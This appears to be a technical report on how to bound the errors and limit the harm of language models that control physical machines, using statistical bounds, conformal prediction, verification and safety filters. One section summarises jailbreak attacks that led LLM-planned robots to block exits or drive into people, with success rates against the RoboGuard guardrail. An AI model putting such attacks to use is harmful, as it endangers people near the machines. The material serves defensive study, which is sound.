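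In *Online Adaptive Probabilistic Safety Certificate with Language Guidance* (2025), the model turns a user's instructions into a safe set and starting assumptions about the surroundings. A faster controller then uses a probabilistic safety certificate to keep the system safe over the long term. Between runs, the model can use recorded data to revise its output, which can correct mistakes in the user's instructions. But the certificate covers only the safe set it receives, so it doesn't protect the system if the model gets a limit wrong.

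The strongest of these proofs comes from computer security. *Stable Agentic Control* (2026) uses language models to configure a company's defences against intruders, and the software restricts the models to a finite catalogue of actions. A machine-checked Lean proof establishes input-to-state stability against an intelligent attacker for any controller that chooses from the catalogue. In tests, Claude Sonnet 4 reduced the attacker's expected gain by 59% compared with a simple fixed strategy. Claude Haiku 4.5 did worse, but the system stayed within the same limits.

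The guarantee therefore holds without a bound on the language model's error, and would hold even if the controller chose from the catalogue at random. A similar catalogue for the simplified cart might contain only targets up to 9 m. The model could then never send the cart to 18 m, but could still send it to 9 m when the correct target was 3 m and somebody was standing at 5 m.

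## Can the error of a language model itself be bounded?

Without a catalogue of that kind, the cart's stability argument needs a value for β(ε), the chance of an error larger than ε, which Du and Chan only assume. They allow this function to be heavy-tailed, so very large errors may be far more common than one would expect from the ordinary ones. They also note that earlier surveys of language models in engineering all lacked a bound on this error. A team could try to get one by testing a sample of outputs, calibrating the model's own confidence, proving a property of the network, or combining guarantees from several layers of the system.

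### Counting failures

Suppose a team tests the cart's model on 1,000 decisions and finds 2 targets beyond the barrier. The observed failure rate is 0.2%, but the true rate could be higher or lower. A Clopper-Pearson interval gives the range of true rates that fit the count reasonably well. At 95% confidence, its upper end is the rate at which 2 or fewer failures would have only a 2.5% chance, and its lower end is the rate at which 2 or more would have only a 2.5% chance. Here it runs from about 0.02% to 0.72%. If there are no failures in n trials, the lower end is zero and the upper end is

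1 − 0.025^(1/n)

or about 0.37% for 1,000 trials. The rule of three gives 0.3%, because it puts the whole 5% chance of being wrong on one side.

The calculation needs independent trials with the same chance of failure, but no knowledge of how the model works. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) applied it to harmful text by sampling responses to one fixed prompt at a time. Sampling found no harmful responses in tests of about 1,000 tokens each, but the upper limits on the chance of a harmful response still ranged from 3.8% to 28.4%, because 1,000 tokens make up only a few responses.

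Their new result is a lower bound that needs no confidence level. A model's possible outputs form a tree in which each branch adds a token with a known probability. The algorithm searches for harmful branches and adds up their probabilities without counting any twice. The true chance of harm is therefore at least that sum, even if the search misses many harmful branches. For one prompt, the sum reached about 1 in a million, although sampling had found no harmful outputs. A lower bound can show that a model is too dangerous, but it cannot show that the model is safe enough. A bound of 1 in a million would rule out the cart's model, which is allowed to fail only about 6 times in 10 billion decisions.

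Both bounds also depend on how accurately the outputs are labeled. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (Samani and Atkeson, 2026) describes an experiment in which GPT-4, now an old model, judged 100 plans for rearranging blocks. A program that checks each step against the rules found 45 of them invalid. GPT-4 accepted 38 of those and rejected one valid plan, so it labeled only 8 plans invalid. The Clopper-Pearson interval for 8 in 100 is 3.5% to 15.2%, far below the actual 45%.

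### Estimating failures too rare to see

Importance sampling estimates how often a rare mistake occurs by sampling from a distribution in which it is common, then weighting each occurrence to correct for the change. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, alter a model's weights until it often makes a chosen mistake, and sample from the altered model. If the altered model gives a bad output 10% of the time and the original gives it once in 10 million, each occurrence counts as one millionth of a failure. They tested more than 300 events, some as rare as 1 in a billion, on two small models. For one family of very rare events, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports a smaller gain for harmful answers, where 1,000 samples gave about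 the same estimates as 10,000 plain samples.

The cart's owner needs a limit, but these are estimates. For the rarest events on the smaller model, one estimate in 20 was typically wrong by a factor of about 16 or more. An estimate can also be far too low if the altered model seldom makes the mistake in one of the ways the original does, and a small sample may not reveal this.

Yang and colleagues hold the input fixed, whereas the cart's camera image changes with every decision. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) addresses variation between inputs by measuring how likely each of a limited set of queries is to produce a behaviour, then extrapolating to the much larger number of queries in real use. The method could predict how often a behaviour would occur even when the evaluation contained no examples of it. But when the researchers instead fitted a log-normal curve to the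 extremes, the forecasts were far too low. The forecasts therefore depend heavily on the assumed shape of the tail, where data are scarcest.

Another approach estimates the chance of a rare, severe error in stages. A team could estimate the chance that the cart's target is wrong by more than 0.5 m, then the chance that such an error exceeds 1 m, and so on, and multiply the results. Six stages with a chance of 1 in 10 each give 1 in a million, and no stage needs a huge test. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, used this idea to measure excessively long responses from GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and other models, with as few as 200 evaluations. They generated the prompts artificially and warn that the results are not failure rates in actual use. The method also needs errors that range from mild to severe. Model B from the earlier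 comparison is either exact or 10 m off, so it makes no mild errors that could guide the search towards severe ones.

### A robot that asks for help

Conformal prediction takes a different route. It lets the model be unsure, and limits how often the correct answer is missing from a list of candidates. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, were the first to use it for robots that plan with a language model. In one of their examples, somebody tells a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave when there is a plastic bowl and a metal bowl on the counter. The method works as follows:

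1. The team collects n situations like those the robot will face, and labels the correct action in each.
2. In each situation, the model lists four possible actions. The software adds "an option not listed here", and the model gives each of the five a probability.
3. Each situation gets a score, which is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct action. A high score means that the model did badly.
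4. The team chooses an error level ε, sorts the scores from lowest to highest, and takes the one at position (n + 1) × (1 − ε), rounded up. Call it q.
5. In a new situation, the robot keeps every action with a probability of at least 1 − q.
6. If one action remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person, who picks the correct action, or stops the robot if the correct action is not on the list.

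With 99 situations and an error level of 10%, q is the 90th-lowest score. If q is 0.7, the robot keeps every action with a probability of at least 30%. If the model gives the plastic bowl 55% and the metal bowl 35%, the robot keeps both and asks for help.

The guarantee comes from counting ranks. If the new situation and the 99 old ones are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them would not change the probability of the data, then the new situation's score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. The score therefore has at least a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the correct action stays on the list. Situations drawn independently from the same source are exchangeable.

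The model's probabilities don't have to be accurate, because the robot asks for help more often when the model is worse. On a set of kitchen tasks with a target of 85% correct choices, the robot asked for help in 67% of cases when it used Google's PaLM 2. With GPT-3.5, which was biased towards the options labelled D and E, it asked in 86% of cases and still met the target. The guarantee covers only the choice of action. The PaLM 2 robot chose correctly in 87% of the kitchen tasks but completed only 76%, since the arm sometimes failed to do what the plan required. The method also assumes that the person answers correctly.

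In a multi-step task, each action affects the next situation, so the steps are not exchangeable. Ren and colleagues therefore treat a whole task as one example and score it by its worst step. Even with a target of only 75%, their food-sorting robot asked for help at some point in 92% of trials.

Later work has tried to reduce the number of questions. Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros (2025), in *CoFineLLM*, trained a small model to leave fewer wrong actions on the list. On simulated errands with a 95% target, the model needed help at 9.7% of steps, compared with 12.7% after ordinary training. The same model needed help at 1.0% of steps with an 85% target and at 13.3% with a 96% target. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) applies conformal prediction to a vision-language model that chooses between a robot's possible behaviours.

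The newest of these systems measures error by whether the whole task succeeds, so it also covers failures of movement. In *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues run complete tasks with many different thresholds for asking for help. They keep the thresholds at which tasks fail rarely enough to pass a statistical test, then choose the one at which the robot needs the least help. In simulation, the robots met their target success rate in 11 of 12 settings and missed it by about one percentage point in the other. The targets ranged from 35% to 80%, and to reach them the robots handed over between 21% and 49% of decisions on average, depending on the model. Even the 80% target permits one failed task in five, which would be unacceptable if failure meant crushing someone's hand.

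### How many examples a guarantee needs

The position in step 4 cannot be higher than n, because there are only n scores. If the team asks for a smaller error level than the data can support, no score is high enough to serve as q. The robot then has to keep every action, so it asks every time. A useful guarantee therefore requires

ε ≥ 1/(n + 1)

Ren and colleagues' 400 examples cannot support an error level below about 0.25%.

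This basic guarantee is also an average over all the calibration sets that the team might have collected. An unlucky set could contain too many easy cases, and the robot would then be overconfident for as long as the team used it. Ren and colleagues correct for this by asking for 99% confidence that their particular set delivers the promised rate. The minimum number of examples then follows the formula for a test without failures, with 0.01 in place of 0.025:

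| Error level | Examples needed, averaged over calibration sets | Examples needed for 99% confidence in one set |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 44 |
| 1% | 99 | 459 |
| 1 in a million | 999,999 | about 4.6 million |
| The cart's yearly target | about 1.6 billion | about 7.2 billion |

Labelling 400 single-step examples took 1.5 hours, so a million would take 3,750 hours at the same pace. Stricter levels are feasible where labels are plentiful. *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (2026) calibrated its estimates of a person's joint positions to 99.99% and measured a miss rate of 1.6 in 10,000, but its system contains no language model.

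Even with a perfect calibration set, a guarantee about average error gives little information about a particular request. Suppose 90% of a robot's requests are harmless and 10% involve the microwave. If the robot is always right about the harmless requests and right half the time about the microwave requests, it is right 95% of the time overall and satisfies a 95% guarantee. The team could calibrate separately on microwave requests, but it would need enough examples of them, and dangerous situations often have the fewest examples.

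Asking for help can also concentrate a robot's errors in the tasks it does alone. The kitchen robot acted alone in 33% of tasks. If all the errors its 85% guarantee permits, 15% of all tasks, fell in that third, the guarantee would still hold, but 45% of the robot's unsupervised choices would be wrong.

### When conditions change or somebody interferes

*When Environments Shift* (2026) warns that conformal guarantees "collapse" once the conditions of use differ from those of calibration. How far they fall depends on the size of the change. A theorem in *Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (2026) gives the limit

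error rate in new conditions ≤ α + ρ

where α is the original error level and ρ is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the old and new conditions give to any event. Suppose that fog, which was absent during calibration, now affects 1 decision in 100, so that ρ is 1%. A 10% error level rises to at most 11%, which hardly matters. A guarantee of 1 in a million weakens to about 1 in 100. To keep it anywhere near 1 in a million, the team would have to know that conditions had changed by no more than about a millionth, and no practical test could show that. A Clopper-Pearson interval has the same weakness, because a failure rate is also the probability of an event.

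Teams can prepare for changes they expect. *When Environments Shift* measures something observable, such as traffic density, and generates artificial calibration data to match it. Samani and Atkeson recommend re-estimating reliability after every change of model or machine. For Liu and colleagues' robot, this means recalibrating whenever it adds new examples to its memory, because those can change its actions even if its weights stay the same. Wang and colleagues' planner stayed above its 95% target in 80 missions with unfamiliar objects and layouts, but the theory did not guarantee this.

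If an attacker chooses the inputs, ρ can be close to 1, and the limit above then allows any error rate. Asking for help does not protect the system if the manipulated input makes the model confident. The mentor algorithm described earlier also asks when an input is unlike those it has seen, but Ren and colleagues' robot asks only when the model's probabilities do not leave exactly one action on the list.

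### Proving something about the network

Formal verification could withstand an attacker, because it proves a property for every input in a defined set. A simple verifier starts with a range for each input, such as the brightness of each pixel, and calculates the range of every value in the network, layer by layer. The ranges tend to grow too wide because the verifier does not record how the values are related. For example, if x lies between 0 and 1, then x − x is always 0, but a verifier that treats the two x's as unrelated calculates a range of −1 to 1. More precise verifiers record such relationships, which takes far more computing.

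According to Nazeri and colleagues, verification has progressed significantly on simpler kinds of network, but existing techniques do not readily apply to language models. The inputs and outputs have too many dimensions, and each output depends on a series of random choices. Yang and colleagues calculate that even GPT-2, a small model from 2019, has about 10⁴⁷ possible outputs of ten tokens. Research on verifying transformers, the type of network behind language models, has mostly examined whether small changes to the input, such as replacing a word with a synonym, can alter the result.

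For the cart, the model's random choices are the easier part to bound. If the model returns a three-digit target without reasoning first, a team with access to its token probabilities could calculate the exact probability of a target beyond 10 m by adding up the probabilities of all such targets. But the result would hold only for one image and one instruction, and the next image arrives 2 seconds later.

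To cover all the images, the team would need a mathematical definition of the inputs for which 8 m is the correct target. It could define "every image that differs from this one by at most 1% in each pixel", but not "every picture of this track in which the loading mark is at 8 m", which includes pictures with rain, shadows or a worker standing in the way. More computing power would not supply that definition. A proof about small pixel changes would protect against an attacker who alters the image slightly, but not against one who paints a second loading mark on the floor.

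### Contracts between layers

If no single method covers the whole system, engineers could give each layer its own guarantee and combine the guarantees. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposes doing this with contracts. Each contract states what a layer assumes about its inputs, what it guarantees, and the probability that the guarantee holds. Each layer's guarantee serves as the next layer's assumption.

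Bensalem and colleagues give the example of a care robot that a caregiver sends to check on residents in three rooms. The first layer checks the plan against the instructions and the house rules, such as no visits during rest periods. The second uses sensor data to decide whether the robot may act under current conditions, and blocks the visit to Room 15 because a clinical procedure is under way there. The third controls speed and force during movement. Bensalem and colleagues argue that no single check can replace all three, because the necessary information becomes available at different times. For example, the system cannot check whether a room is free before observing it.

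If the guarantees hold with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, the union bound gives

chance that all three hold ≥ p₁ + p₂ + p₃ − 2

If three layers each have a guarantee that holds with 99% probability, all three guarantees hold together with at least 97% probability. A more exact calculation multiplies the probability that the first guarantee holds by the probability that the second holds given the first, and then by the probability that the third holds given both.

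The contracts combine the layers' failure probabilities, which must be established separately. To keep the total risk below 1 in a million, three layers that share the risk equally would each have to fail less than once in 3 million uses. By the rule of three, demonstrating this with 95% confidence would take about 9 million trials per layer without a failure. The lowest layer may not need this testing if engineers can prove its guarantee from physics, but the layer that interprets the instruction would still need it.

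Bensalem and colleagues acknowledge several limitations. Standard formulas for independent trials do not apply because each step in an agent's work depends on the previous ones, and the alternatives have not been extended to layered systems like this one. When engineers combine the separate estimates, the uncertainties add up. If one language model serves several layers, they may all fail together. The combined bound then remains valid but becomes too pessimistic, since three layers at 99% that always fail at the same time are jointly safe 99% of the time. Gradual changes in the surroundings weaken the guarantees by an amount that nobody can yet calculate for language, because that would require a measure of distance between meanings. In systems with several agents, the first layer also cannot verify messages from other machines.

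The formula counts the system as safe only if all three guarantees hold. If the cart's model sends a target of 18 m and an independent brake stops the cart at 9.5 m, the formula counts a failure because the first guarantee did not hold, even though nothing was damaged. For a team that mainly wants to avoid collisions, this gives the model's error too much weight.

### One irreversible decision

Suppose a language model proposes opening the drain valve of a chemical tank whose contents cannot be recovered once drained. A team could ask the model the same question 1,000 times. If it names the same valve every time, the Clopper-Pearson limit on the chance of a different answer is 0.37%. This limit measures only consistency, because the model may have misread the label all 1,000 times. Bounding the error requires someone who knows which valve is correct, and that person could check the proposal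 directly.

Conformal prediction doesn't need the answer in advance. With 400 labelled cases from the same plant, a team can be 99% confident that the correct valve will be missing from the list in at most about 1.1% of similar cases. This holds as long as the plant, the model and the kinds of request don't change and nobody tampers with the inputs. The team still can't tell whether a particular request is one of the 1.1%, and if the list contains a single valve, the system would open it without asking anyone. A team that cannot accept a risk of about 1.1% has to collect many more labelled cases or ask a person every time.

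## Can harm be limited when the model's error cannot be?

A team that cannot show that its model errs rarely enough can instead try to bound the consequences of its errors. Du and Chan treat a safety filter as the main way to override or adjust a language model's commands. The filter needs no estimate of how often bad targets occur, because it responds to each one the same way, whether they arrive once a year or every 2 seconds.

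### A filter for the cart

Engineers often build a filter around a control barrier function, a formula that gives each state of the plant a number, h. The number is zero or positive in the states that the filter allows and negative everywhere else. For the cart moving forwards, h can be the distance to the barrier minus the distance the cart needs to stop:

h = (10 − position) − v² / 4

The filter limits how fast h can fall. For a state x and a command u, *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026) gives the condition as

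∇h(x)ᵀ (f(x) + B(x)u) ≥ −α h(x)

The left side is the rate at which h changes. The plant moves at f(x) without a command, the command adds B(x)u, and ∇h(x) converts the total into a change in h. Because the constant α is positive, h may fall quickly while it is large, but the permitted rate of decrease shrinks to zero as h does, so the plant never crosses the edge. For h to count as a control barrier function, every state must have some permitted command that satisfies the condition.

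The filter then solves a small optimisation problem, over and over:

minimise ‖u − u_nom‖², subject to the condition above

Here u_nom is the command the ordinary controller outputs. If it satisfies the condition, the filter passes it on unchanged; otherwise, the filter replaces it with the closest command that does.

On the cart, the command is an acceleration, and the condition works out as

acceleration ≤ 2 × (αh / v − 1)

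Suppose the cart is 2 m from the barrier, α is 1 per second, and a target of 18 m makes the controller request full acceleration, 2 m/s². At a speed of 1 m/s, h is 1.75 and the filter cuts the acceleration to 1.5 m/s². At 2 m/s, h is 1 and the filter brakes at 1 m/s². At about 2.8 m/s, h is zero and only full braking satisfies the condition. Above that speed no command does, so the filter must brake early enough that the cart is going no faster than 2.8 m/s when it is 2 m from the barrier.

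A smaller α makes the filter intervene earlier and more gently. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2025) describes the same choice for controllers that work in steps. There, h may lose at most a fixed share of its value at each step. If that share is 100%, the filter acts only at the edge of the safe set.

The proof that the plant stays inside the safe set assumes continuous control, as *Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems with Input Delays* (2020) points out. A real filter holds each command until it has calculated the next. *Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems* (2021) warns that meeting the condition only at those moments does not make the plant safe, and adds a margin for whatever can happen in between. If the cart's filter acts every 0.1 seconds, the cart may travel for that long before the brakes come on, so 2 m from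 the barrier its speed must satisfy

0.1 × v + v² / 4 ≤ 2

This lowers the limit from 2.8 to 2.6 m/s, or to 2.4 m/s if the motor could be accelerating at full power during the wait. The table gives the highest safe speed 2 m from the barrier for a cart that holds its speed between checks.

| Filter acts | Braking at 2 m/s² | Braking at 1 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| Continuously | 2.8 m/s | 2.0 m/s |
| Every 0.1 seconds | 2.6 m/s | 1.9 m/s |
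| Every second | 1.5 m/s | 1.2 m/s |
| Every 2 seconds | 0.9 m/s | 0.8 m/s |

A filter as slow as the language model would have to limit the cart to 0.9 m/s, which is a good reason to use a small, fast program as the filter instead of a second language model.

If water halves the cart's real braking to 1 m/s² while the filter is still set for 2 m/s², the filter allows a speed of 2.6 m/s at 2 m from the barrier and applies full braking 0.1 seconds later. The cart now needs about 3.5 m to stop, so it hits the barrier at 1.9 m/s. The proof and the program contain no mistakes, but the proof only covers a cart that can brake at 2 m/s².

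Even with good brakes, the filter only keeps the cart from hitting the barrier. If nobody corrects the 18 m target, the cart creeps towards the 10 m mark and stays there, almost 2 m past where it should have stopped. *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (2026) notes that a controller that would reliably settle at its target may no longer do so once a filter modifies its commands. A robot can stop safely in front of an obstacle and stay there without completing its task.

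### Checking everywhere the robot could go

A suitable h is generally hard to find for a machine more complicated than a cart. A filter can instead calculate where a proposed plan might take the machine. *Safe LLM-Controlled Robots with Formal Guarantees via Reachability Analysis* does this for a small wheeled robot whose speed and turning come from GPT-4o, an older model. The researchers recorded 600 steps of the robot driving in an empty space. The software uses these data to calculate a region that contains every position the robot could reach under the plan, allowing for noise. If the region touches an obstacle, the software adjusts the plan and checks again. If it cannot find a safe version in time, the robot continues with the last plan that passed.

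The proof works because every approved plan ends with the robot at a standstill. The robot starts where it can safely stay, so it has a safe plan at the beginning. From then on, it either receives a new approved plan or finishes the old one, so it always has a way to stop, however bad the model's proposals are.

The robot had no collisions in the simulated tests, and the method also steered a small real car around obstacles. The tests used three-step plans, which took 0.04 seconds to check with three obstacles and 0.08 seconds at the slowest. At its top speed of 0.5 m/s, the robot travels 4 cm in 0.08 seconds. A ten-step plan with five obstacles took 0.22 seconds to check, long enough for the robot to travel 11 cm. That distance matters because the method lets the robot come within 10 cm of an obstacle.

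The theorem assumes that obstacles stand still, that the robot senses all of them instantly, that noise stays within known limits and that the recorded data cover the robot's behaviour well enough. A person walking across the room breaks the first assumption. The second is also hard to meet. The simulated robot's laser scanner took one reading every 5 degrees, so at a distance of 1 m neighbouring readings are about 9 cm apart and the scanner can miss a chair leg.

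### Checking a plan against rules

Some requirements concern the order of events and not a distance. Engineers can state these in temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". Xu, Liu and Kong (2026), in *SafePilot*, use it to check plans from a language model. In one of their examples, a driver has to visit cities C and D before going to G:

not at G until (visited C and visited D)

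The model's first route passed through C but reached G without visiting D. The checking software returned the rule that the route had broken, and the model's second route included a detour through D. Checking and revision continue until a plan passes or the system reaches its limit, which was 20 attempts in the main tests. A language model also translates the user's rules into logic, but a human expert has to review the translation before the software uses it, only once for each set of rules.

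Any plan that SafePilot outputs therefore obeys the reviewed rules, but Xu and colleagues do not guarantee that it will output one. On puzzles in which a robot arm rearranges blocks, it found fewer valid plans as the number of blocks rose from 5 to 13. A missing plan is a bigger problem for a moving cart, which cannot wait for one as the arm can. The guarantee also covers only the plan, so it can rule out placing a block on top of one that is already covered, but it cannot ensure that the gripper holds on to the block.

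*Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) describes RoboGuard, a system that does not rely on an expert. RoboGuard gives a second language model the robot's current map and a few general rules, such as "do not physically harm anyone". The second model turns these into temporal-logic rules for that place, such as never driving to the person in the hallway. Conventional software then checks the planner's proposed plan against these rules and replaces the plan if it breaks one. The second model does not receive the user's request, so wording that manipulates the planner does not reach it.

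The researchers tested RoboGuard on seven harmful tasks, including blocking an emergency exit and driving into somebody, each worded in ten ways and tried in three simulated settings. Under the most effective of the attacks prepared in advance, the robot carried out unsafe plans in 92.3% of trials without RoboGuard and 2.3% with it. With RoboGuard, the robot still completed every safe task. On a real wheeled robot, the same kind of attack always succeeded without RoboGuard and never with it.

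A fortyfold reduction is a large gain for any robot that strangers can talk to, and it makes the choice between the two systems easy. But it does not bound the worst case, since about five of the 210 attacks still succeeded. Attacks that could also use RoboGuard's internal state succeeded 5.2% of the time. At that rate, an attacker has an even chance of succeeding within 13 attempts, if the attempts are independent. The perfect score on the real robot came from 35 harmful requests, which by the rule of three is compatible with a failure rate of up to 8.6%.

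RoboGuard has something like a worst-case guarantee, because its checking software enforces whatever rules it receives, regardless of the plan. Its weakness is that a language model writes those rules. When Ravichandran and colleagues stopped that model from reasoning step by step before writing them, the attacks' success rate in the office setting rose from 4.3% to 12.8%. It reached 25.7% when they also made the model's output more random. They attribute the increase to worse rules, so most of RoboGuard's failures are probably due to errors by the model that writes the rules.

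### Rehearsing in simulation

Wang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code*, kept language models out of the safety check. An agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 writes its own control programs for an apparatus at Duke University that holds two charged particles in an electric field and controls them with lasers. Before a program can run, separate software executes it in a simulator and lists every operation it would perform on the hardware. The software compares the frequencies, amplitudes, voltages and pulses with limits the operator has set for each device, and blocks the program if any value is outside its limits. An approved program receives a single-use token valid only for its exact contents, and nothing reaches the hardware without a token.

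Operations that risk irreversible damage to the hardware need a token from the human operator. The operator also approves other steps with lasting consequences, such as switching off the field that holds the particles, which loses them all and means reloading the trap. A human token can cover a set number of repeats, and the operator can revoke it at any time. The agent cannot use the most hazardous equipment. The software rejects any program that would operate the oxygen supply's high-voltage line or valve, and the oven that provides the atoms is not connected to the agent.

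According to Wang and colleagues, the filter guarantees only that no program will drive a device past its limit, provided the operator has declared the device and set the limit. The filter does not judge whether an experiment makes sense. The guarantee also excludes programs whose later operations depend on measurements taken during the run, because the simulator follows only one path through a program. A program with 20 yes-or-no measurements could have more than a million paths.

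Within this scope, the filter rejected every action above a configured limit in the team's tests and approved all 631 legitimate calibration programs. The team designed it for an agent that makes honest mistakes. When they tried to defeat it, they found gaps that they have not yet closed, so they do not claim that it would stop a determined attacker. Against mistakes, its guarantee, unlike RoboGuard's, does not depend on which language model writes the programs.

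JPL's engineers also simulated Claude's commands before the Perseverance drives of December 2025. They had to avoid what happened to an earlier rover, Spirit, which Anthropic says drove into a sand trap in 2009 and never moved again. The engineers also reviewed the route using ground-level photographs that Claude had not seen. These showed sand ripples on either side of a narrow corridor more clearly, and the engineers divided the route more finely there. A second review of the orbital images alone might have missed this, because details too small to appear in those images would still have been missing.

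The rover's own navigation system also gave it some protection during the drives by steering around obstacles between waypoints. According to JPL, human planners usually place waypoints no more than 100 m apart. The system cannot plan far ahead, so it could avoid a boulder but could not choose a better overall route. The engineers kept the slow human review for a decision that nobody could reverse, and they still estimate that using Claude will halve the time it takes to plan a route.

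### Proving safety before the machine runs

If a language model writes a control program once and the machine then runs it unchanged, engineers can verify the program in advance. Suppose the model writes a program that starts full braking when the barrier is less than 1 second away at the cart's current speed. At 3 m/s, the cart begins to brake 3 m from the barrier and needs 2.25 m. Every trial at up to 4 m/s succeeds. But a verifier that considers all speeds up to 6 m/s has to show that

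v² / 4 ≤ v

and it finds that this fails above 4 m/s. At 5 m/s, for example, the cart brakes 5 m from the barrier and needs 6.25 m. The engineers can correct the program or limit the cart to 4 m/s.

A proof of this kind does not weaken with use, because a fixed program that is correct for every position and speed stays correct. But each new version needs a new proof, so the cart can no longer respond to an instruction that nobody foresaw. Verification also gets much harder as programs become less restricted. Wang and colleagues note that when measurements determine how many times a loop repeats, reviewing the code cannot in general establish that the loop will end.

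Rodríguez and Sánchez, in *SafeTap*, instead prove the filter correct in advance, so the language model can stay in use. Claude Sonnet 4.5 translates instructions such as "trot slowly and turn left" into a 17-bit code for a simulated four-legged robot. Another 20 bits describe the ground, the slope, nearby obstacles and other conditions. Because both codes have finitely many values, software can work out beforehand how to satisfy the rules for any proposal from the model under any conditions. One rule limits the robot to speed level 3 on slippery ground. During operation the filter only looks up its response, which takes about a tenth of a millisecond.

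In 480 simulated runs of 1,000 steps each, the robot broke the rules 495 times without the filter and never with it. This result follows from the proof because the simulator describes the world with the same codes as the filter. Rodríguez and Sánchez acknowledge that a real robot would add sensor noise, contact forces and rounding errors. The speed rule applies to the commanded speed rather than the actual speed, so a heavy robot that runs onto ice will keep sliding for a while whatever the command is.

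### What every filter needs

All these designs depend on correct limits, a valid model of the plant, reliable sensing, timely computation and a feasible fallback. An error in any of them can cause harm even if the filter's program is perfect.

Limits that are each correct can still miss a combined effect. In the trapped-ion apparatus, several channels can feed one laser beam. If three channels may each supply 5 milliwatts and the equipment can take only 10, the channels can damage it together while each stays within its limit. The operator therefore has to write a separate limit for their total power.

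The plant model has to include properties that cameras do not measure. Gao and colleagues point out that an image can indicate an object's shape but leave its mass, friction and contact with other objects uncertain. A team can allow for this uncertainty by assuming the worst plausible value. If the cart's filter always assumes braking of 1 m/s², water on the track no longer causes a collision, but the cart also runs more slowly on dry days.

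A sensor error with a known limit requires only some extra margin. If the cart's position reading may be wrong by up to 0.2 m, a cart that appears to be 2 m from the barrier could be 1.8 m away, so a continuously acting filter must lower its speed limit from 2.8 to 2.7 m/s. A margin cannot cover a sensor that is stuck or that somebody has tampered with, because its error can be any size.

If the computation takes too long, the system needs a safe action to take in the meantime, and for many machines stopping is not safe. In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues define a safety filter as a monitor, a fallback and a rule for switching between them. They observe that most guardrails for language models have only the monitor and refuse when it detects a problem. An agent that refuses to steer a car heading for an obstacle can cause a crash. They train a small language model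 as a guardrail that detects danger and supplies a safe alternative. This could help where nobody can write down the plant's equations, but training does not prove that the alternative is safe, so a team would again have to measure how often it fails.

### Which liquid is in the cup?

A filter can only act on what the system measures or estimates. If the filter on a serving robot receives only a cup's position, speed, tilt and weight, h is the same for 200 g of water and 200 g of bleach, so the filter has to let the robot serve both or block both, however good its mathematics is.

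Engineers can sometimes turn such a hazard into one that a filter can handle. They could fit a chemical sensor, or lock the bleach in a cupboard that the arm cannot open, so that safety depends on where the bottle is rather than on how the robot's software interprets the label. Neither measure is practical for every substance in a household.

A safety rule stated in words has to be translated into physical limits. Huang and colleagues explain that a rule such as "avoid humans" is useful only once it refers to particular objects and areas. A language model can make that translation for situations that no engineer listed in advance. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026), one of several recent attempts at this, trains a single filter that takes the instruction itself as an input. It also describes an earlier system in which a language model turns free-form instructions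 into safety requirements, other software matches them to objects in a three-dimensional view, and a filter enforces them in real time.

If the model labels the bleach as water, however, the filter will let the robot serve it. The filter was supposed to make errors in the model's commands harmless, but the limit it enforces depends on the model's labels, so the team still needs to bound the model's error in order to bound the harm.

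That bound is easier to get than the original, mainly because a system needs new limits less often than new commands. Suppose a model makes a dangerous mistake once in 10,000 outputs. If it sends the cart a target every 2 seconds, it makes about 1,600 such mistakes a year. If it writes only one new limit a day, the chance of any such mistake in a year is at most 3.7%. One limit a day also leaves time for a person to check it, as SafePilot's expert does. People can also supply some of the rules. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026) bases its check on two published safety standards, one for machinery in general and one for personal care robots, and tests it on 230 tasks that experts selected.

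Engineers can also let the model tighten limits but never loosen them. On the cart's track, the model could add a limit at 6 m if it detects a pallet there, but it could not move the barrier's limit beyond 10 m. If the model overlooks a pallet, the cart is no worse protected than without the model, and if it reports one that does not exist, the cart stops early unnecessarily.

Even a tighter limit can arrive too late to obey. A cart at the 5 m mark doing 4 m/s can stop at 9 m, in time to avoid the barrier. If the model now adds a limit at 8 m, no command satisfies the filter's condition, and the filter can only brake as hard as possible. If there is a pallet at 8 m, the cart will hit it, because full braking had to start by the 4 m mark, before the model added the limit.

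## When should average performance decide?

Caution can make a machine useless, as with a cart that never moves, and it can also hurt people. A bound on collisions leaves out the harm from stopping a machine, switching to a backup, or keeping an older and more dangerous system. These drawbacks are the strongest argument against Du and Chan's order of priorities.

### What caution costs

Suppose a monitor checks every target the cart's model sends, and 1 target in 100,000 is dangerous. The monitor catches nearly all of the dangerous targets but also rejects 1 safe target in 1,000. At 43,200 targets a day, it stops the cart about 3 times a week for a dangerous target and about 300 times a week for a safe one. An operator who finds that about 99 stops in 100 were needless may soon restart the cart without checking for danger.

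*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US cybersecurity agency CISA wrote with eight partner agencies, lists false alarms among the risks of using AI in operational technology, the computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment. The agencies warn that false alarms can cause unnecessary downtime and safety incidents, and can distract operators into making further mistakes. They want owners to know how the number of false alarms compares with the number of real ones.

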